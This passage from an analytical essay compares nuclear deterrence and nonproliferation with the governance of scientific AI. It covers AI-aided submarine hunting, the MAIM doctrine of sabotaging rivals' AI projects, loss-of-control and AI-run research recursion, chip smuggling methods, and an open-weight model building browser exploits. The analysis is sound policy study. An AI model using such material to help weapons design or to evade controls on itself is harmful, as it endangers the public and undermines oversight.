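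The fighting in 2025 went further. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. Over the next four days both countries used drones, missiles and fighter aircraft. India hit air bases deep inside Pakistan, including one close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, before a ceasefire on 10 May. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, said this year that the conflict was challenging the logic of nuclear deterrence, when some world leaders were promoting nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack.

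India and Pakistan stopped fighting after four days in 2025, and fear of nuclear war was probably one reason. But India has struck harder in each successive crisis. It sent soldiers across the Line of Control in Kashmir in 2016, bombed a site in Pakistan proper in 2019, and attacked air bases in 2025. The strategist Glenn Snyder pointed out in 1965 that smaller attacks look safer when both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war. After each crisis that ends without nuclear war, later leaders may conclude that they can go a little further.

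Nina Tannenwald offered a rival explanation for the absence of nuclear war in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). Deterrence can't easily explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, where its enemies had none, though their Soviet allies did. Tannenwald argued that people had come to see any use of these weapons as abhorrent, and that leaders either shared this view or feared how others would react. The norm took time to develop. In 1955 President Eisenhower could still say publicly that he saw no reason not to use them on military targets, as one would use a bullet.

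Surveys suggest that the taboo may be weaker among the public. In an experiment that Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, a majority of Americans approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. But answering a questionnaire is different from giving the order, and presidents have been more reluctant than the survey would predict. Fear of retaliation, revulsion and luck probably all helped to avert nuclear war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the long peace has led governments to behave as though deterrence will work for ever.

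A taboo on the misuse of scientific AI would be hard to build. Everybody can tell whether a country has used a nuclear weapon, and most people have seen pictures of Hiroshima. But a dangerous question to a predictor may look the same as a harmless one, and no disaster has yet made people recoil from asking dangerous questions.

### Three holders of a scientific AI

Whether the deterrence condition is met depends heavily on who has the technology. The table uses invented numbers and measures each holder's gains and losses by that holder's own values.

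| Holder | Chance of punishment (p) | Cost of punishment (C) | p × C | Gain (G) | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State whose weapon gives away its origin | 95% | 1,000 | 950 | 100 | Yes |
| Anonymous group with a pathogen | 5% | 100 | 5 | 10 | No |
| Attacker who does not fear death | 95% | 0 | 0 | 10 | No |

If the state used a predictor to design a new kind of missile, ordinary nuclear deterrence would discourage its use about as well as before. Radar operators would see where the missile came from, and the victim or its allies could destroy far more than the state had gained from the attack. Deterrence would not stop the state from designing the weapon, because radar cannot detect research. It might also fail to prevent an attack if the leader expected to lose power and be killed anyway, since retaliation would then make the leader's fate little worse.

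A state could also hide its role, as the anonymous group does. If it released a pathogen secretly and the chance of being identified fell to 8 per cent, its expected loss would fall to 80, less than the gain of 100. Investigators would find it hard to raise that chance. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. The FBI took almost seven years to settle on a suspect, Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, who died before prosecutors could bring charges. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building. The strain was harmless, and the neighbours complained only about the smell. The authorities learned that the spray was anthrax only after the cult attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995.

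For the group in the table, *p* would have to rise above 10 per cent for the threat to work. Harsher sentences can't easily substitute for better detection, because a court can only punish one person so much. A company that ran the predictor on its own computers could give investigators a log of suspicious questions, and the predictor itself might help them trace an outbreak. Neither would help much against a group that ran its own copy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) asks researchers to work out how the United States could keep its threats credible when the identity of an attacker is in dispute. An attacker would have good reason to prolong the dispute, for instance by leaving evidence that points to somebody else.

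Threatening to kill an attacker who expects to die is useless at any level of *p*. Such a person may still care about a family, a movement or a homeland, but punishing relatives for the attack is unjust, and punishing a movement may be what the attacker wants. Denial is more promising, because someone willing to die for a cause still wants the attack to work. Vaccine stocks, early detection of outbreaks and control over dangerous materials all lower the chance of success.

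Threats also cannot deter people who cause a disaster by mistake. A laboratory that trusts a wrong answer about a virus expects no harm and no punishment, so a threat does not affect its decision, although strict liability might make it check more carefully.

### Finding the submarines

Deterrence works best between states, but scientific AI might also weaken it there by undermining the second strike. To destroy a submarine or a missile on a truck, an attacker has to know where it is. In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without one confirmed success. A predictor would be well suited to this task, because searching for a submarine means estimating how probable it is that the submarine is in a particular stretch of water, given the sensor readings.

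An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how a very advanced AI might search for submarines using signs such as tiny disturbances in sea temperature and swirls in their wakes. The AI could combine these faint signals with satellite images and predictions of a crew's habits. Rendall and colleagues add another worry from the literature, that a missile defence could be good enough to stop whatever survived a first strike.

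Deterrence can survive quite good detection of submarines, but it weakens sharply as detection approaches perfection. Suppose a country has five submarines at sea and an enemy has a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each. The chance of sinking all five is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one survives. A single American missile submarine carries about 90 warheads. By the first-strike formula, ignoring the cost of the attack itself, the prize would have to be worth about 70 per cent of what the attacker stood to lose in retaliation. At 99 per cent per submarine, the chance of sinking all five rises to 95 per cent and the necessary prize falls to about 5 per cent of that loss.

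This calculation assumes that each submarine's chance of being detected is independent of the others', but a scientific discovery could make that false. If a predictor identified a physical trace that every submarine leaves, all five would become detectable at once. Britain and France are more exposed, since either may have only one submarine at sea.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them, according to Rendall and colleagues' summary of his chapter in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). The Modern War Institute essay also predicts that AI will help the side that is hiding. Swarms of underwater drones could imitate the sound of a missile submarine, and false images could corrupt a satellite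 feed. In Ukraine both armies already use large numbers of decoys that look real to radar and heat sensors. The essay suggests that uncertainty about the balance might discourage a first strike, because an attacker could not trust its own information. But it might also drive both sides to build more weapons and spy more aggressively.

The doubts about finding submarines seem better founded than the fears, at least for the large arsenals, because an attacker would have to hit every target at nearly the same time with a method it had never tested in war. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make a government quick to fire in a crisis. Such a government might put more missiles on alert or adopt launch on warning. A government may also believe rumours about a rival's AI more readily than rumours about its missiles, which it can count.

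### Sabotage as a deterrent

If a government thought that a rival's AI would soon make its nuclear weapons useless, it might attack while they still worked. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using this temptation as a deterrent. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of such a system, they predict that its rivals will sabotage the project, perhaps first by covertly interfering with training and in the end by destroying data centres. Fear of sabotage should deter states from making the attempt, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

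The plan covers goalless AI as well as agents. According to the paper, a rival has reason to fear a superintelligence because its owner may lose control of it or use it to dominate everyone else. A Scientist AI that worked as designed would remove most of the danger of losing control, but its owner could still use it to design weapons or speed up AI research. A rival watching the data centre could not tell whether the owners were using the AI to search for new drugs or for submarines.

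The system can be stable only if states roughly agree on which projects are intolerable, can see what the others are doing and can stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe responses that both sides understand in advance. They also want data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few civilians, and ways for rivals to verify each other's activities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security at AI companies would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for a rival superpower to get in. Each act of sabotage would also teach the victim to close a gap, so sabotage might stop working.

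MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens an attack before the rival has done any harm. Mazarr, a RAND analyst, objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the logic of the Cold War. He argues that MAD kept the peace because neither side could benefit from a first strike, and that MAIM would make first strikes normal policy.

### Objections and replies

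One objection is that the threatened loss is too small to deter a state from racing. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes the RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, who argued that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose success is worth 100 and a sabotaged state loses 10 repairing the damage. A state that expects sabotage to work 80 per cent of the time still gains 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12 on average by racing. Sabotage would have to succeed more than about 91 per cent of the time before the state could expect to lose by racing. The saboteur could make the punishment harsher, but that would bring both sides closer to war.

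Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the policy would be useful even if a rival kept racing. The rival would have to spend money on protecting its project, might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to talk. These are sensible reasons to think that threats of sabotage could slow a race and make it less reckless, but they do not show that the threats would prevent one.

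Red lines are harder to draw for AI than for nuclear weapons. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that a missile launch is unmistakable, but a country can move towards superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven, with no moment at which one side suddenly gains complete dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help, is a usable line. They expect it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. They add that vague threats can work, since no rival has brought down the American power grid even though nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on it would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

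Their example has some force, but a blackout is public, whereas the recursion would happen inside a company. The move to full autonomy is also gradual, and Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible in the work that coding agents do for AI companies. Two governments could therefore disagree in good faith about whether the line had been crossed.

AI progress is also difficult to observe. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives an example in which American spies could notice China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is close to a breakthrough, when it is only building a national cloud service. Spies who watch the chips could also miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that cost much less to develop than competing American models. Spying closely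 enough to detect a breakthrough also makes it possible to steal one, so each side would suspect the other's inspectors.

Nuclear inspectors had better tools than AI inspectors have. According to the Modern War Institute essay, American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by catching radioactive dust on paper filters. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors later distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable way to measure what an AI system can do. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily, and that security at most AI companies is poor. These facts help a spy find a project, but not judge how dangerous it is.

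The most serious worry is escalation. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. That possibility might deter an adversary from sabotaging an American AI project. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI facilities in the other without using nuclear weapons. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, fear a balance in which each side watches the other with growing paranoia. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over another's apparently harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, they note, and they think a visible intelligence explosion might lead a state to take a similar risk.

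Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that a government that saw a rival approaching dominance would consider an attack even without a written doctrine, and that a known ladder of responses is safer than improvising. This is persuasive if AI really does confer sudden dominance. If progress is gradual, a doctrine of preparing to attack rivals' data centres may create a danger that would otherwise have been small. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a related dilemma for anyone who wants to race. If superintelligence could break nuclear deterrence, rivals would have reason to attack before it was finished, and if it couldn't, winning would not bring the decisive advantage that justified the race.

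Several analysts now prefer resilience. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each hide, disperse and defend its own so that neither could expect to get away with a first strike. Two other RAND analysts, Frelinger and Mueller, take a similar position in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They model their plan on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry, and want a country that can survive a bad turn in the competition without having to win it. According to Hatz, Seth Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that rival AI powers might coexist fairly peacefully if each could credibly threaten to retaliate for attacks on its AI infrastructure.

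These plans conflict with MAIM, because mutual sabotage requires data centres that an enemy can reach, whereas resilience means putting them out of reach. Resilience is closer to what made nuclear deterrence stable, because it rewards patience and gives a government that misjudged a rival's progress time to find out. But it provides an AI equivalent of a second strike only if the losing side can still act after the winner has pulled ahead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that it could not, because the leader in AI would dominate in every field. If that is right, even well-protected data centres would not provide a second strike, but they probably would if Mazarr is right about gradual progress.

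Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a country that races makes its rivals more likely to do the same, so holding back can be in its own interest. They prefer international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence. Rendall and colleagues observe that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, which would leave time to try cooperation.

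None of these arrangements deters the anonymous group with a 5 per cent chance of being caught. The group has no data centre worth sabotaging and no cities to threaten, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues combine deterrence between states with efforts to keep dangerous AI from other actors.

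## Can nonproliferation limit who becomes an operator?

Threats will not stop a group that expects to escape punishment or does not fear it, so the remaining option is to keep the dangerous technology out of its hands. Governments have tried to do this with nuclear weapons since 1946. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might be able to make them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. This is partly because of diplomacy and partly because a bomb requires fissile material, which is very hard to produce and may have no equivalent in AI.

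### What each extra operator adds

Suppose each operator has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that no operator affects the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year among *n* operators is then

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

| Operators | Chance of a catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

The operators in the last row are as careful as those in the first, but there are far more of them. The 0.01 per cent figure is invented. If Hellman's rough estimate of a 1 per cent annual chance of nuclear war is right, each of the nine nuclear states poses about ten times that risk.

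The formula leaves out how operators affect each other. A nuclear war takes two sides, so the number of pairs of nuclear states may matter more than the number of states. Nine states form 36 pairs, and 25 would form 300. The risk would not necessarily rise in proportion, because few of those pairs would have anything to fight about, and Kenneth Waltz expected the rest to deter each other.

Operators can also share a fault. If 10,000 laboratories ran copies of the same predictor and it was wrong about a virus, they might all make the same mistake at once. For a given risk per laboratory, shared faults make a catastrophe less likely in any particular year but more severe when it happens.

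The formula also assumes that every operator is equally dangerous. Suppose 9,990 of the 10,000 operators would never cause a catastrophe and the other ten each have a 10 per cent chance of causing one each year. The average is still 0.01 per cent, and the total risk is 65 per cent, almost the same as before. Turning away 9,000 operators at random would cut the total to about 10 per cent, but turning away the ten dangerous ones would eliminate it. Nonproliferation mostly reduces the number of operators, because governments rarely know in advance which ones are dangerous.

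### The material that limits the number

Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the variety that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical and only slightly heavier. Enrichment plants separate the two by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and bombs usually need about 90 per cent. Reaching 20 per cent takes roughly nine-tenths of the work needed for weapons grade. The other route is plutonium, which forms inside reactor fuel. Workers have to extract it chemically from intensely radioactive waste. Both routes need large, expensive plants that are difficult to hide.

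In 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. The committee doubted that inspectors could police national plants, because a government could switch from peaceful to military work too easily. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations that June, adding penalties that no country could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy them first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted.

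Hatz lists too much secrecy, domestic politics and worries about sovereignty among the reasons support for international control faded. Carl Robichaud, who directs philanthropic funding for nuclear security, adds in the magazine Asterisk that neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a danger they shared. The United States also had less time than it thought. A 1949 American intelligence report predicted a Soviet bomb by about mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one a few months after the report circulated.

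### The treaty and the pressure behind it

Forecasters in the 1950s and 1960s mostly assumed that any country able to make the bomb would do so. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no such country had yet resisted the temptation. A secret study behind Kennedy's warning about proliferation named eight states that might have nuclear weapons by 1973, including Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany. Of the eight, only China, India, Israel and South Africa built them.

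The United States and the Soviet Union each had their own reasons for keeping the bomb from their allies, and together they negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Under the treaty, states that had not tested a nuclear weapon promise never to acquire one and to accept inspections. In return, they get help with civilian nuclear technology, and the states that already had the bomb promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. France and China stayed out until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, which marks a boundary without stopping anyone from crossing it.

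India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The test prompted governments to strengthen the nonproliferation system. The main exporting countries listed equipment they would sell only under inspection, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. By 1975 membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had almost doubled, from 46 to 91.

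Alliances reduced the demand for nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend allies that went without the bomb and put pressure on those that wavered. South Korea dropped a weapons programme in the 1970s after Washington threatened to withdraw its support. The Soviet Union kept its allies from trying. States outside these alliances risked sanctions and air strikes if they sought the bomb, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

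Robichaud thinks there are only nine nuclear states mainly because most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages of the bomb and decided against it. About two dozen countries have kept some of the technology they would need if they changed their minds. Robichaud's explanation is persuasive, but governments had time to decide because bombs are physically difficult to make. A state that wants one has to spend years building conspicuous plants, and other countries can use that time to influence it with promises or threats. Diplomacy would have had much less chance to work if a government could build a bomb in a few days.

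### Counting kilograms

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare its records with their own measurements. They also attach seals, install cameras, and take swabs that can reveal tiny traces of enriched uranium or plutonium.

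The IAEA bases its inspection goals on "significant quantities", the amounts of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of that much weapons-usable material within about a month. These figures are partly conventions. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and some critics think a skilled designer could use less.

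Accounting for nuclear material is inexact. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its instruments are accurate to within 1 per cent, its records could be off by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, even if nothing has been stolen. Inspectors at such plants therefore rely heavily on cameras and seals.

The larger weakness was that inspectors could normally visit only what a state had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. They also found that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and quicker access but applies only in the roughly 140 states that have accepted it. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

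A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, evaded the nonproliferation system by copying centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor in the 1970s. He used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme and later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya also received drawings of a warhead, but when it gave up its programme in 2003 it was still far from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb, because it had to build and run the centrifuges itself. Someone who stole an AI model would not need to build a comparable factory to use it.

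*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) describes the IAEA's record as extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq in the late 1980s. But Robichaud thinks a government that cheated carefully and patiently enough would probably succeed. Both could be right if few governments have wanted a bomb badly enough to be patient.

### The system in 2026

Efforts to limit existing arsenals have always been weaker than efforts to stop new states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the limits on arsenals are now close to collapse. New START, which had capped the long-range warheads that Russia and the United States could deploy, expired on 5 February 2026. According to *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), the two governments reportedly reached an informal understanding to stay within the limits for six months, without agreed definitions or inspections.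 Lewis expected American submarines to start leaving port with more warheads, and Russia would have no way of knowing.

In May 2026 the treaty's members held their five-yearly review conference in New York and failed to agree on a final document for the third time running. The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and Russia had blocked it in 2022 over a Ukrainian nuclear power station it had occupied. This time the main obstacle was a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that American delegates insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned attacks on Iranian nuclear sites.

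Before the draft failed, the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises worked together to remove specific commitments to disarm. United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) notes that a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control also disappeared. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) warns that other members will conclude that the five care only about stopping everyone else from getting nuclear weapons. It still calls the treaty's record on preventing proliferation impressive by historical standards. The treaty remains legally binding on its 191 parties, and the next review is in 2031.

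Iran is the most immediate test of the inspections. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025, and more nuclear sites came under attack in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites, and *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that it has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. Just before the first strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, or about ten significant quantities.

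Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to a confidential IAEA report described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran's envoy says that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster.

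The strikes may have delayed an Iranian bomb, but they also wrecked machinery that inspectors had been watching and left the IAEA unable to track the uranium, the material that matters most. For a year and a half, nobody outside Iran has been able to confirm where it is.

### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

In his thought experiment "easy nukes", the philosopher Nick Bostrom removes the need for scarce fissile material. He supposes that the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In the passage that Robin Hanson quotes in his Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, governments might ban nuclear physics, or try to eliminate all glass, metal or sources of electric current. Societies might also split into factions that fight nuclear civil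 wars until nobody can make another bomb.

Suppose anyone could build a nuclear weapon at home. If only one person in ten million tried to destroy a city each year, and every bomb worked, a world of eight billion people would lose 800 cities a year. Security guarantees would not help, because most attackers would not be governments, and inspectors could not check every home. Almost nothing in the nonproliferation system would remain except policing and the norm against using the weapons.

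Nuclear weapons were unusually easy for governments to contain because they need a rare and troublesome material. Nobody arranged this, and Szilard could not have known in 1933 how difficult bombs would be to build. The nuclear record therefore doesn't prove that governments can contain any dangerous technology if they try hard enough.

A predictor alone would not make it easy to build a weapon of mass destruction, because a nuclear bomb would still require uranium and a pathogen would still require a laboratory. But it might reveal a much simpler way to enrich uranium or make a virus, removing a bottleneck that other safeguards depend on. Nobody knows whether such shortcuts exist, and people with a predictor built to look for them would be among the first to find out.

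### Three ways to become an operator of a predictor

Counting the operators of an AI is more complicated than counting nuclear states, because the technology can be shared in several forms.

| Way of becoming an operator | What it takes | Nearest nuclear equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model | Very large numbers of advanced chips, money and skilled staff | Building an enrichment plant |
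| Running a copy of the weights | The file and far fewer chips | Getting hold of a finished warhead |
| Sending questions to somebody else's copy | An account | None |

Nonproliferation could plausibly keep the first group small. The second is the hardest to control, because one leak can turn a handful of operators into thousands. The size of the third depends on the company's own filters and identity checks.

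### Chips in place of uranium

Chips are the best candidate for an AI equivalent of fissile material, because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia dominates their design. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced ones and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, put the combined American and Chinese share of the world's AI computing power at more than two-thirds.

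AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects that a supply cartel works only if nobody can get the product elsewhere. It argues that the lead of a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States is temporary, and that export controls encourage rivals to develop substitutes. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same chips.

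Chips differ from uranium most clearly in that the amount needed falls over time. The uranium-235 in a significant quantity is still 25 kilograms after decades of inspections, because physics sets the minimum. Suppose a model needs 100,000 chips today and better methods cut the requirement to a third of its previous level each year. After three years, about 3,700 chips would be enough. A regulator who kept the original threshold would miss most new operators, but lowering it each year would soon mean supervising ordinary companies.

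American policy has changed direction several times in 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the country's export controls, loosened the rules on selling Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case decisions. In May BIS reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that they also need a licence to supply the foreign branches of companies based in China.

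Until November, US export rules mostly governed where a chip went, not who used it. A company in Shenzhen could legally log in to Nvidia chips in Malaysia. This gap matters more for AI than it would for uranium. A company that rents chips to train a model can download the result, whereas taking home the output of a rented centrifuge hall would mean moving a heavily guarded material. BIS (2026) announced a rule to close the gap, and it took effect on 19 November.

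Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to supply chips they know will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 H200 chips, counted across linked data centres. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. The threshold could hinder the training of a leading model, but a small group that only wanted to run a stolen one would need far fewer chips.

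Smuggling has continued throughout. eNCA's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled. An analyst it quotes says Chinese companies still train their models on the latest Nvidia chips, though the new rules have largely cut off Chinese laboratories' access to newer and more powerful ones. Huawei plans to release its next AI chip early in 2027. Chinese firms can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them, since electricity is cheap and the state subsidises the hardware.

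These controls therefore seem to delay the spread of AI but not prevent it. They also differ from the NPT in purpose. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted fewer nuclear states, so they could enforce the treaty together. The chip rules are meant partly to keep American companies ahead of Chinese ones, which gives China a strong reason to evade them. Stalin similarly feared that the Baruch Plan would preserve the American nuclear monopoly.

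### Weights that anyone can copy

Unlike a warhead, a model's weights can be copied, so a thief can leave the original in place and make more copies for others at almost no cost. Moving reactors, centrifuges or scientists across borders is conspicuous, as Klyman and Piliero point out, but a file can cross a border unnoticed.

Many developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI (2026) found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. The gap was about three months in October 2025, so it is not steadily closing. In computer hacking the lag was six to seven months this October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A British government institute put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

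Downloadable models can already do things that used to take specialists. Software developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI gave such fixes for the Firefox browser to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For six Firefox releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

If the four-month lag holds, a company that withholds its weights gives the world about four months to prepare. That is useful for patching software but far too short for stockpiling vaccines. By comparison, the Soviet Union took four years to copy the American bomb, and only nine states have nuclear weapons after 81 years.

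A Scientist AI would face the same problem even if LawZero guarded it perfectly. Another developer could publish a predictor with similar abilities, or an ordinary language model good enough for most of the same purposes. The United States does little to prevent this. A January 2025 rule would have put the weights of some advanced models under export control, but the government never enforced it. The November 2026 rule abolished the export-control category for weights while tightening the controls on chips.

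### Can an inspector check a computation?

IAEA inspectors can identify a secret enrichment plant from a few particles of dust. Afina and Lewis argue that AI leaves no comparable trace, so the agency's methods would not work for AI.

Others think inspectors could count the hardware instead. Hatz describes a 2023 study in which Mauricio Baker argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods in advance. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also argue that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

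Counting chips works well in principle. If a data centre declares 100,000 chips and has secretly sent 2 per cent of them elsewhere, an inspector who checks 200 at random has a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. But the inspector has to be sure that each chip is genuine. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes an American indictment involving servers made by Super Micro. In August 2025 the company's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers, but prosecutors allege that they saw non-working dummies and that the real machines had already gone to China. That December, according to the indictment, a broker and others used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a government inspection. The broker has pleaded guilty to four counts, and a Super Micro co-founder has pleaded not guilty. Neither Super Micro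 nor Nvidia is a defendant.

If a chip proved its identity electronically, removing its label with a hair dryer would not disguise it. Finding out what the chip has computed is harder. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could then repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training and check that the snapshots match what the developer declared. This could show that a company had trained a Scientist AI and not an agent, as long as it had declared all its chips. It would not show what users later asked the system, which a hospital or drug company would have good reasons to keep private.

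Baker's optimism thus seems justified for large training runs but not for copies of trained models. Nuclear inspectors can also monitor large plants more easily than small hidden stores, as Iran's missing uranium shows, but uranium can't be copied the way a model can.

### An IAEA for AI

OpenAI's leaders argued in 2023 that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported an agency on that model, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has pointed to the IAEA as an example. The idea remains popular. In September 2026 a candidate to succeed Guterres called for rules like those for nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

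Robichaud's main doubt is that the IAEA enforces standards that already exist. Engineers agree on what makes a reactor safe and which activities lead towards a bomb, but there is no such agreement about AI. AI Frontiers adds that nuclear weapons have a simple threshold, since even a crude bomb transforms a state's position, whereas AI becomes useful by degrees. A treaty could ban states from crossing a clear threshold, but it is much harder to say when a gradually improving predictor should come under international control.

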